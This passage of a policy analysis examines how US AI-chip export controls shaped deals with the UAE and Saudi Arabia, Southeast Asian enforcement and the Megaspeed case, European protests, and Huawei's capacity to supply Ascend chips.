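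Chinese companies also saw an opportunity in the Gulf. Huawei helped build mobile networks in both the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and in 2023 it opened a cloud region in Riyadh. US concern about Huawei's role in the UAE's network had helped stall a sale of F-35 fighter jets to the UAE in 2021.

G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group founded in 2018, was the company that most worried US officials. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. G42 had worked with Huawei and the Chinese genetics company BGI, and its investment fund held shares in Chinese technology companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials feared G42 could pass advanced US technology to China.

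US controls did not yet cover remote access, so G42 could have let a Chinese company train a model on chips in Abu Dhabi without smuggling any of them.

### G42 chooses a side

G42 began cutting ties with China within two months of the October 2023 rule. That December, its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both the US and China and was phasing out Chinese hardware. In January 2024, the chairman of the House of Representatives' committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42. By February, G42 had announced that it had sold its holdings in Chinese companies.

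Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 on April 16, 2024, for a minority stake, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed a binding security agreement, with assurances to the American and Emirati governments, and G42 promised to remove Huawei equipment from its systems.

The timing suggests that the chip controls mattered, but they weren't the only pressure on G42. It also wanted access to American models and cloud services, and it was at risk of being blacklisted by name. The break was also a company decision that did not bind the rest of the country. When G42 removed its Huawei equipment, Emirati mobile operators did not have to do the same.

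### Slow licenses before 2025

BIS had promised in October 2023 to presume approval for most Gulf buyers. But Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that US officials had slowed licensing of large shipments to the Middle East while they reviewed the security risks of AI development in the region.

Microsoft's own figures give an idea of the scale. In November 2025 the company disclosed that, under licenses from the Biden administration, it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips in the UAE. By TPP, that is:

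21,500 × 4,992 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 6,800 H100-equivalents

This was somewhat less compute than OpenAI had used to train GPT-4 several years earlier, and Microsoft was among the buyers the US government trusted most.

Some of G42's compute needed no export license because it was in the United States. In 2023 G42 began paying Cerebras, a California chip company, to build AI supercomputers, the first in Santa Clara. Like Chinese companies using machines in Malaysia, G42 rented or owned machines where the law allowed and used them from its home country. This arrangement was workable for the company but did little for the UAE government, which wanted a domestic data center industry.

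### The agreements of May 2025

President Trump arrived in Riyadh on May 13, 2025, the day BIS announced that it would withdraw the diffusion rule, and went on to Qatar and the UAE. During the tour, the UAE unveiled plans for a joint AI campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of power, which would be the largest such facility outside the United States (Hancock 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). Its core is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips that G42 is developing with American partners. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it.

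Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE buy 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least until 2027, though neither the US nor the UAE announced a number. G42 would get a fifth of the chips, and American companies building data centers in the UAE would get the rest.

If all of those chips were GB300s, the reported quota would amount to about 1.9 million H100-equivalents a year. The diffusion rule would have allowed the UAE 49,901 over three years. G42's share alone, about 385,000 H100-equivalents a year, would have exceeded the 320,000 that a validated company could have held in one country in 2027. The comparison slightly overstates the increase, because the diffusion rule did not limit the number of validated companies and let American cloud companies add their own chips. Even so, Washington had apparently moved from rationing the UAE's chips to treating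 the country as a main site for American AI abroad.

In return, the UAE agreed to build, finance or invest in data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as the ones it was getting. It also promised to bring its security rules closer to Washington's and to protect the chips from diversion. Two months earlier, it had announced a plan to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, mostly unrelated to chips.

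Saudi Arabia acted through Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund and launched the day before Trump arrived. Nvidia agreed to supply 18,000 GB300s at first and several hundred thousand chips over five years. The Saudi government promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, but this general pledge did not require a matching American data center for each Saudi one.

### Announced, licensed and delivered

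Companies still had to apply for export licenses after these agreements, and the first approvals took months. Microsoft received licenses in September 2025 for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, or about 19,000 H100s. In October, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies' projects in the UAE. The buyers did not include G42, and the approvals came after the Emiratis had firmed up their plans to invest in the United States.

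Saudi Arabia won approval on November 19, 2025, while its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, was visiting Washington. According to Hancock, the Commerce Department authorized exports of up to 35,000 GB300s to G42 and Humain, hours after Humain announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Reports differ on whether each company could buy 35,000 or the two had to share them. Even if they split the total equally, each would have received about 67,000 H100-equivalents, more than the diffusion rule's limit for a whole country.

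The table keeps plans, permissions and deliveries apart, because press reports often ran them together.

| Buyer | Announced or reported | Licensed | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE as a whole | 500,000 chips a year, two-government agreement reported in May 2025 | No single license for the quota | No confirmed total |
| Microsoft in the UAE | Part of the American companies' share | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s in September 2025, besides earlier licenses | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s by November 2025 |
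| G42 | 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster | Up to 35,000 GB300s in November 2025, possibly shared with Humain; no license needed since July 10, 2026 | No confirmed figure |
| Humain | 600,000 chips in November 2025; a first program of about 27,000 GPUs in October 2026 | Up to 35,000 GB300s in November 2025, possibly shared with G42 | No confirmed figure |

Humain's license covered at most 6 percent of the chips the company said it wanted. Eleven months later, in October 2026, its detailed plans were still on the scale of the license. Humain and Nvidia announced a program of about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts, starting in the last quarter of the year, with large deployments to follow from mid-2027.

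That program works out to about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, which allows a rough check of the other promises. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use about 110 megawatts, a ninth of Stargate UAE's capacity. The full Abu Dhabi campus would hold about 1.6 million chips, so filling it would take more than three years even if the UAE received the whole reported quota every year. Humain's planned 500-megawatt data center with Elon Musk's company xAI would need around 160,000 chips. Most of the Gulf's AI capacity in late 2026 was therefore still only planned, and Washington had yet to license most of the chips that Saudi Arabia's plans called for.

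The war with Iran could have upset those plans by making the Gulf a more dangerous place to put billions of dollars of hardware. Nvidia's Ruth Berry said the company remained committed to the region (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Nvidia would be expected to say this because it has orders to protect, but its October program with Humain is consistent with the statement.

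### The UAE's new status

The Iran conflict improved the UAE's standing in Washington. On July 10, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which cover chemical and missile concerns, to A:5, the group for trusted partners. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the change to the UAE's defense partnership with the United States and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Removal from D:4 also ended restrictions on support for Emirati drone programs.

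Emirati companies cannot buy AI chips as freely as Indian ones, although both countries are in A:5. According to the Federal Register notice, BIS kept the license requirement for AI chips in force throughout the UAE, except for buyers on a list of approved names. India's listing exempts every Indian company without a Chinese parent.

The list covers the UAE's government agencies, including its armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors. It also covers G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, as well as eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic, a leading American developer, is not on the list, and BIS did not explain how it chose whom to include.

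The exemption for G42, the UAE's most important AI company, expires in nine months, on April 6, 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise. If G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, as the notice puts it, they will have to apply again to keep their status. BIS did not define what becoming a U.S. company would involve, but it could mean moving the headquarters, a new parent company, or a change of ownership. No other country's national champion has faced a comparable demand under the chip controls.

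Other companies in the UAE can apply to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and considers the applicant's compliance record. BIS also promised to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company with large stakes in AI, but made no such promise for an Emirati hospital group or a small AI firm.

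The UAE government welcomed the decision (Ata, 2026, *UAE welcomes US decision to upgrade its export control classification*). Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, says it could bring revenue to American technology companies. BIS expected the upgrade to save exporters only about 50 license applications a year across all types of goods. But one application can cover tens of thousands of chips, so the time an application takes matters more to a buyer such as G42 than the number of applications.

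### Who controls the data centers

American companies are meant to own or run most of the compute in the UAE. They were to receive four fifths of the reported quota, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate Stargate UAE, which G42 is building. In Saudi Arabia, Humain has a larger role, and xAI is a partner in one of its sites.

The Commerce Department made the November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain conditional on strict security and reporting requirements. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities. An approved company also needs a license to resell its chips to a buyer who isn't on the list.

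These conditions make it easier to track the chips than to track who uses them. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser when the agreements were made, argued that diversion would be easy to notice because the chips come in racks weighing about two tons, and an inspector could visit the data center and count them. A count would show whether G42 still had its chips, but not whether customers in China were using them remotely.

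The November 2026 rule closes that gap by requiring a license to rent more than about 758 H100-equivalents to Chinese companies. G42's exemption doesn't cover these rentals, because under the July notice, companies on the approved list still need the licenses BIS requires for particular uses and users, and the new control is one of those requirements. G42 can therefore buy 100,000 chips without asking BIS but would need a license to rent 1,000 H100s to Alibaba to train a language model.

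### What the November 2026 rule requires in the Gulf

The rule restored the license requirement for countries in group D:4, including Saudi Arabia and Qatar, whose companies had also needed licenses before. Qatar signed the San Francisco Declaration of the US-led Pax Silica group on November 15, but that did not exempt it from the requirement, which took effect four days later.

The UAE's position is harder to work out, but an Emirati company that is not on the approved list should assume that it still needs a license for both the most powerful AI chips and weaker ones. For the most powerful chips, the July notice had relied on the diffusion rule's worldwide license requirement, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went on enforcing against unapproved buyers in the UAE. The November rule abolished that requirement, and the UAE was no longer in D:4. However, BIS introduced its new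 country requirements as an addition to the "current license requirements," and in July it had named the UAE in the requirement for weaker AI chips. Requiring a license for the weaker chips but not the stronger ones would make little sense.

The table shows the result for four kinds of buyer that want H100s for use in the country named.

| Buyer | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government ministry | No license | License | License |
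| The main national AI company | No license for G42, until April 6, 2027 | License for Humain | License |
| Another local company | License, unless BIS approves it | License | License |
| Microsoft | No license | License | License |

The last row is unusual because BIS exempted American companies from the new requirement in Malaysia, Singapore and the three other states it named, but not from the requirements for the older country groups. Microsoft can bring chips into Johor or Abu Dhabi without a license but needs one for Dammam or Doha. BIS considers the risk of diversion in Malaysia higher than normal and has not said the same about Saudi Arabia. The difference in license requirements comes from a list of countries with missile programs of concern.

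### Did access draw the Gulf away from China?

Supporters of the agreements argue that the Gulf states will build data centers anyway, and that Washington should want those centers to use American chips under American conditions. If Washington refuses to sell the chips, they say, the orders will go to Huawei. Their best example is G42, which gave up Chinese hardware and shareholdings, gave an American company a board seat, and accepted limits on its customers, all to get chips and software that China could not match.

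The prospect of access to US chips was enough to get G42 to break with China. This is a narrower conclusion than people who cite the example usually draw. G42 made the break in 2023 and early 2024, when BIS was slowing licenses down and well before anyone had offered the company 100,000 chips a year. It is harder to tell what the large offers of 2025 added, since G42 had little left to give up in China by then. The offers did secure Emirati money for American data centers, but that is a different aim from getting Gulf companies to cut ties with China.

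Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, made a related case for the July upgrade, saying he expected it to make AI more secure and calling some of the commentary on it inaccurate (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). His argument has some merit, because a company with a valuable exemption has a strong reason not to lose it by cheating. It applies less well to the Emirati armed forces, because their exemption has no expiry date and revoking it would cause a diplomatic crisis.

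Critics in Congress come from both parties. In November 2026, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, urged Congress to pass several bills on chip controls, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, called for including such controls in the annual defense bill. Their main worry is that China will end up benefiting from American chips. The bills would only partly affect the Gulf, and Hancock notes that Congress has little direct say over licenses, which the executive branch issues.

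Another objection is that Washington loses its leverage once the chips arrive, since it can't easily take back 35,000 GB300s from Abu Dhabi. But the performance of AI hardware doubles about every two years, so a Gulf data center that stops receiving new chips soon falls behind. BIS can withdraw an exemption as quickly as it granted this one, without public notice or comment, and the expiry date on G42's status suggests that it meant to keep this leverage. It has less leverage over buyers who already own enough compute for their purposes. Surveillance and drone guidance, for example, need far fewer chips than training a leading model.

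The objection that I find hardest to answer on the supporters' behalf is about location.

The UAE would control the land, the power supply and the law at the largest AI site outside the United States, even if American companies run the machines. It could use that control to pressure the operators in a dispute, much as Washington can pressure the UAE by withholding new chips. The site is also within range of Iranian missiles. An American company can insure a building against some of these risks, but it could not quickly replace several gigawatts of compute.

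### What capital and energy could buy

The Gulf states could offer to spend more on chips than most buyers could. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of about $1 billion for 13,000 GB300s, the 35,000 chips licensed in November 2025 would cost around $2.7 billion, and 500,000 chips a year would cost $38 billion annually. By comparison, India's government had set aside $500 million for computing over five years. The UAE could also promise to match each data center at home with one in the United States, a promise Malaysia or Pakistan could not have made.

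The UAE's energy supply strengthened its position because American companies were short of power. Microsoft and OpenAI wanted sites with enough electricity, which gave them a reason to want export licenses for the UAE. Nvidia also lobbied on the Gulf's behalf. After its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down in November 2026, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the deals would survive because they were based on agreements between governments, but would progress more slowly without Huang. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to pay more attention to compliance and announce fewer big deals.

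Saudi Arabia and Qatar stayed in D:4 when the UAE left, although both have large sovereign funds and abundant energy, and Qatar hosts the biggest American air base in the region. Money and energy were therefore not enough by themselves. BIS based the UAE's move to A:5 on military cooperation and Emirati export controls, and the exemptions for AI chips on the May 2025 agreement, which included matching investments. The UAE had also started earlier, since G42 had broken with its Chinese suppliers more than a year before Saudi Arabia's Humain existed.

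Washington still set demanding terms. G42 waited six months after the May 2025 agreement for its first license under it, longer than American companies did, and its later exemption came with a deadline for becoming an American company. India had offered no comparable investment but could buy chips throughout this period without seeking permission. The Gulf states used their wealth to get around a restriction that had never applied to India because of its place on the old weapons lists.

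## How did Southeast Asian, European and other states respond?

Malaysia and Singapore, like India, were not on the old weapons lists, so until November 2026 their companies could buy AI chips without a license. Chinese AI companies came to depend on both countries, renting compute in Malaysia and often dealing with companies based in Singapore. The two governments tried to protect their access to American chips by policing the trade themselves. The diffusion rule of January 2025 caused offense in Europe and Israel, where governments mostly protested.

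### Malaysia's data centers and their customers

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and had 117 approved projects by November 2026. Many are in Johor, across the water from Singapore, which stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much land and power.

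Some of the customers are American cloud companies and others are Chinese. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, notes that data centers in the region could legally provide computing power to Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent until November 2026. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand's Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of data center capacity in ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, at roughly 32 to 63 percent. That range is wide, so it supports only the loose conclusion that Chinese business is a large part of the boom and that an operator in Johor would lose a noticeable amount of revenue by giving it up.

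Chip imports grew along with data center construction. Malaysia's purchases of processors from Taiwan rose steeply in early 2025, which some American observers took as a sign of smuggling. But filling dozens of new data centers would produce the same rise, and customs data don't show who used the chips or whether they stayed in the country.

Singapore's figures are even easier to misread. According to 2025 statistics reported in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026), Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its global revenue to Singapore, but only 1 percent of the chips were used there. Most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, because the buyer's office there pays and the seller ships them straight to a data center elsewhere, as is ordinary practice for multinational companies. A Singaporean invoice is therefore weak evidence of where a chip is.

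### Singapore prosecutes under its own law

In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies over server purchases. By the end of the month, prosecutors had charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to suppliers about who would end up with the servers. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said that servers worth about $390 million had come from the American companies Dell and Super Micro and gone on to Malaysia. He did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

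Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so sending an Nvidia server to China is not in itself an offense there, but lying to the seller is. Prosecutors can therefore win a case over such a lie without showing that any chip reached China, and a conviction would not establish that one did.

Singapore's home affairs ministry also complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help despite repeated requests, especially over Super Micro (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). This is Singapore's account, but the complaint is awkward for Washington because the best records of what an American server company sold, and to whom, are in the United States.

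### Malaysia's permits of July 2025

Malaysia acted under pressure five months later. In early July 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had drafted a rule to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. On July 14, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or transiting high-performance AI chips of US origin needed a Malaysian permit and had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance.

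The permit requirement gave Malaysian customs a legal reason to stop a shipment, which it had lacked when only American law forbade the transfer. But the requirement applied only to chips leaving Malaysia or passing through. A company that imported chips for a data center in Johor didn't need a permit, so the government still had no list of who owned AI chips in the country. The requirement also didn't affect Chinese customers who used the chips over a network.

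Washington did not issue the July 2025 draft, and Malaysian buyers stayed free of the license requirement for another 16 months. The permits may not have caused this delay, since Thailand was in the same draft and got the same delay, and the administration was divided over chip exports throughout this period.

### The Megaspeed case

In 2024, the US began investigating Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centers across Southeast Asia. Singapore included the company in its own inquiry in February 2025. That June, officials from the US Bureau of Industry and Security inspected the company's goods, documents and use of the chips on site, with Singapore's help.

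On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule that put Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil under a license requirement.

Press coverage has tended to merge two suspicions about Megaspeed. The first is that it diverted chips to China. The second, described in McQue (2026), *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, is that it sold Chinese companies remote access to chips in its data centers. Diversion would have broken US law, while remote access was generally legal at the time, though the US government disputes this for some past arrangements in its November 2026 rule. Evidence that Alibaba had used Megaspeed's chips would therefore not be evidence that Megaspeed had smuggled any.

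Neither suspicion has been proved in court, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Singapore investigated Alice Huang over possible false declarations about server purchases, not espionage. It gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information to the police and barred her from returning. In November, Washington put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its trade blacklist, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Blacklisting has serious consequences for the companies, but the US government can do it on reasonable suspicion, without a trial.

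The scandal explains the rule's timing better than its content, because BIS had known about remote access since 2023 and the administration had considered restricting Malaysia and Thailand well over a year earlier.

### Singapore and Malaysia react to the license requirement

Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 17 that the government could facilitate more American checks on companies in Singapore, and promised "clear and firm" action against businesses that used the country to get around other states' controls. He expected some effect on transshipment but thought Singapore could manage it. The government was more concerned about chips that companies and data centers use in Singapore.

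In return, Singapore wanted "trusted access" for legitimate companies. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, discussed this the same day with Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements. Neither side announced an exemption.

Malaysia's first response was to comply. Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, said on November 18 that data centers should follow the American rules, and he welcomed the "clear direction" they would give investors. But he also said that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips, and that without shipping documents it could not accuse companies. A day later, the government announced that it would review chip shipments with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). It was already investigating Megaspeed's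 local unit, and it told all 117 approved projects not to host the seven blacklisted firms or lease them capacity.

On December 1, Johari told parliament that he had asked Washington for the names of companies importing Nvidia's advanced chips. He wondered how the Americans expected Malaysia to enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". Under the new rule, exporters must name Malaysian buyers in their license applications. Exempt American companies must file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS will soon have most of the names Johari wants and can decide how many to share.

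Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was more combative. He told parliament on the same day that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States. He said it would not accept conditions that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he had told President Trump this at the ASEAN summit in Manila.

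Anwar drew a red line over factories, rejecting something the November rule does not demand. The rule restricts the AI chips that companies bring into Malaysia and the Chinese customers who rent them. He may have been describing a wider trade negotiation, or choosing a subject on which he could safely sound firm. His statement did not change the license requirement for Malaysian data center companies.

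By December 6 his tone had changed again. Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) quotes him calling the matter "quite worrying" but under control for now, and saying that tens of thousands of workers could be affected. He was still negotiating with Washington, but he also wanted ASEAN to take a common position and had begun talks with Wong about a joint approach. A common position will be difficult to reach because Singapore wants trusted status for its own companies and would gain less from that status if every neighbor also had it.

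### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Thai officials mostly played down the rule. Coglianese (2026), in *Thai central bank sees limited impact from US AI chip curbs*, reports that an assistant governor of the central bank expected little effect if Thai businesses could meet US requirements, because the rule was not an outright ban. The Commerce Ministry pointed out that only 0.7 percent of Thailand's chip imports came from the US. But it was worried enough about data center investment to seek talks with Washington about the criteria and exemptions, according to the business news site Bangkokbiznews (2026).

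The 0.7 percent figure understates exposure to US export controls. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and many arrive inside servers assembled elsewhere in Asia, so customs officials don't record them as American. The US license requirement still covers them through the foreign direct product rule. By October 2026, imports for data centers had helped push Thailand into a record current account deficit.

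Thailand's Board of Investment had a better argument: the country's main digital investors are American (Bangkokbiznews, *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ*, 2026). American companies are exempt from the new license as long as the exports are reported, so a boom led by Amazon, Google and Microsoft could continue much as before. The exemption does little for Thai-owned operators. An industry source in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) said they faced slower purchases and higher costs, and had to find out who ultimately owned each customer and whether that customer was renting the chips to someone else. Analysts in the same article thought some corporate customers might move to the American platforms.

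Indonesia and Brazil were much less prominent in the public argument during these weeks. Indonesia has a direct interest in the Megaspeed case because one of the blacklisted affiliates, PT Megaspeed International, has an Indonesian form of company name. Indonesia could also join the common ASEAN position that Anwar was seeking, whereas Brazil has no group of neighbors under the same restriction.

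### Why is Brazil on the list?

The official reason for all five countries is a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This is easy to follow for the four in Southeast Asia. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026) that they had acted as transshipment networks. That doesn't explain Brazil, which is far from the Asian server trade and has had no public case comparable to Megaspeed's.

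Chinese investment is one possible reason for putting Brazil on the list, but the other controls already cover it. ByteDance's TikTok announced plans in 2025 for a very large data center in Ceará, in Brazil's northeast. A Chinese-owned company needs a license to receive AI chips in any country. A Brazilian company also needs one if it buys chips to rent more than about 758 H100-equivalents to ByteDance, unless the chips are for an exempt use such as recommending videos. Listing Brazil therefore adds a requirement only for buyers that are neither Chinese nor American, such as a Brazilian bank or university.

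The reason could also be political. Trump had imposed a 50 percent tariff on many Brazilian goods in 2025, partly over the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, and a license requirement gives Washington something else to offer in negotiations. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule rather than BIS. An expert at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this had never happened before in their experience. It makes a political motive somewhat easier to believe, but it isn't evidence of one. Officials may also have had unpublished intelligence about diversion, or have wanted to act before Brazil's data centers were built. The public record doesn't settle which explanation is right, and a government will struggle to get off the list without knowing why it was added.

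### Chip sellers go further than the rule

Companies moved faster than governments. By November 26, sellers of Nvidia chips were warning neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) not to lease capacity to Chinese customers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* (2026). The rule allows such rentals below the threshold, and above it with a license. But a seller has little reason to explore these options for a customer, since it risks penalties if the customer miscalculates.

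Thailand Business News' *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments* (2026) reports that in early December Nvidia told server suppliers and manufacturing partners to halt shipments immediately while it adapted to the rules. If the halt was as wide as the headline suggests, it also delayed deliveries to buyers in countries where no license is needed, including India. A few weeks' delay matters less than a refusal, but it is a spillover that no one could have predicted from the Country Groups.

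Data center operators in the five countries had to start checking their customers. Garekar writes that those in Singapore will need to audit direct and indirect ownership to make sure no client is controlled from China or an arms-embargoed state. Some projects that depended on Chinese tenants were likely to be delayed or redesigned. BIS took 38 days on average to process a license application in 2023, before it had to deal with Southeast Asia's data centers, according to the United States Studies Centre's *The US AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Operators who already provide significant compute to Chinese companies have until mid-February to obtain a license. An average wait would leave them several weeks to prepare the application, but a longer queue could leave them too little time.

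### What Pax Silica membership was worth

Singapore had done more than most countries to show that it was on Washington's side. It was a founding member of Pax Silica and signed the group's San Francisco Declaration on November 15, the day before the Commerce Department announced the license requirement.

Malaysia and Thailand, which did not sign the declaration, got the same terms as Singapore, so membership gave no protection from being listed. Membership may still help a country get off the list. Teo met the head of BIS within a day, and the two governments used the language of partnership to describe their talks. But Anwar met Trump in person that week, so non-members also had access to senior Americans.

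### The protests of January 2025

The diffusion rule of January 2025 created a different problem for European governments. It placed 10 of the EU's 27 members in the top tier and the other 17 in the middle tier, even though the EU is a single market. A company in Munich can normally sell a server to one in Warsaw as easily as to one in Hamburg, but under the rule the sale to Warsaw could have needed a US license.

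The European Commission objected on the day BIS issued the rule. Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioners for technology and trade, said they were concerned about restrictions on "selected" member states and their companies. They wanted the whole EU to be able to buy American AI chips without limits, and called the bloc "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They had raised the matter with the outgoing administration and looked forward to discussing it with the next one.

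Poland had the strongest sense of grievance. It spends more of its national income on defense than almost any other NATO member, hosts American troops, and had just taken over the rotating presidency of the EU's Council. Its digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, objected to the restriction and wanted Poland to have the same access as Washington's other close allies. Portugal, a founding member of NATO, had a similar case, with the added irritation that Spain next door was in the top tier. The United States Studies Centre lists the treatment of allies such as Portugal and Austria among the main criticisms of the rule. (Austria is in fact neutral and not in NATO.)

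Switzerland wanted to join the countries with unrestricted access. It could not appeal to an alliance or to the EU's single market, and it based its case on research. The national supercomputer, Alps, which went into service in 2024, contains more than 10,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. Importing another machine like it would have used about a fifth of the country's three-year limit.

Israel had been exempt from the 2023 license requirement, but the diffusion rule ended that advantage. Nvidia has one of its largest engineering operations in Israel, so the country could end up short of chips that its own engineers had helped design. Israeli officials hoped that the incoming Trump administration would move the country up a tier.

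BIS did not give any country a better position under the rule between January and May 2025, and then it dropped the limits for everyone. The protests may have contributed to the withdrawal, since BIS cited the damage to diplomatic relations. But the Centre describes sustained pressure from American industry, and Kessler called the rule "divorced from commercial reality", which is a concern of companies more than of allied governments.

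### Policing, protest, bargaining and waiting

The table compares these responses with the Gulf states' bargaining.

| Response | Main examples | What the governments did | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | Singapore, Malaysia | Prosecuted or investigated companies, required permits, helped with US inspections | License requirement imposed anyway |
| Protest | European Commission, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel | Demanded the same access as the top tier | No country limits, after a withdrawal that covered everyone |
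| Bargaining | UAE, Saudi Arabia | Offered investment and, in the UAE, a break with Chinese suppliers | Large purchases approved; exemptions for named buyers in the UAE |
| Waiting | Thailand | Played down the effect and asked for clarification | License requirement unchanged |

Protest seems to have been the most successful response, but American companies were lobbying for the same outcome as the Polish and Swiss governments, because the diffusion rule put ceilings on Microsoft, Amazon and Google as well as limiting about 120 countries. The November 2026 rule names five countries and exempts American companies from the license, so Microsoft has no reason to lobby for its Malaysian competitors. Nvidia does, because it wants to sell to them, but it had just lost its chief executive in a scandal about chips and China.

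Singapore's experience is discouraging for governments that expect enforcement to earn them an exemption. It had opened an investigation, brought charges and let American inspectors in, all more than a year before the rule. These efforts may even have counted against it, since investigating diversion produces public evidence that it is a problem there. But Singapore would probably have prosecuted people for lying to suppliers regardless of US chip policy, because its economy depends on foreign companies trusting its courts and paperwork.

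Malaysia is now trying both policing and bargaining, but it has less to offer than the UAE because it can't finance data centers in the United States on the same scale. It does have factories that test and package chips for American companies, which would give it leverage if Anwar can make the license requirement part of a trade negotiation. That may be why he keeps bringing up chips made in Malaysia.

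Waiting does Thailand little harm while American companies are doing most of the building, and comments on the rule are open until January 19. The harm falls on local operators, because a Thai company that has to wait for a license while Amazon does not may permanently lose customers, even if the US later takes Thailand off the list.

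## Did the limits push third states towards Chinese chips and models?

Nvidia and other opponents of the controls have often warned that countries will turn to China if the United States limits what they can buy. American companies would then lose sales, and Washington would lose some influence over how those countries build and use AI. A case supports this warning only if a US limit stopped a buyer from getting American chips and the buyer then chose a Chinese supplier. Some buyers will instead wait for a license, rent from an American cloud company or do without.

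Third countries can turn to China for chips, cloud services or models. Huawei's Ascend chips would replace Nvidia's directly. Customers of a Chinese-run cloud service rent compute instead of buying chips. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone may download, replace American models rather than American chips, and many users run them on Nvidia hardware. In early December 2026, there was apparently still no confirmed sale of Ascend chips to an AI data center outside China. Chinese models had spread much further, including to countries where companies could buy American chips freely.

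### How many chips could Huawei spare?

Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026. The newest, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100. Allowing for the mix of models, Huawei's 2026 output would equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia.

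Some published figures look higher because they count dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei plans to produce up to 1.6 million dies. Each Ascend 910C contains two dies, so the 600,000 910Cs in the same plan would use 1.2 million.

Third states could want far more chips than Huawei could supply. Huawei's entire output for 2026 would have filled the diffusion rule's per-country limit for only 17 of about 120 countries. The UAE's reported yearly quota of Nvidia chips alone is worth more than twice what Huawei could make for all its customers.

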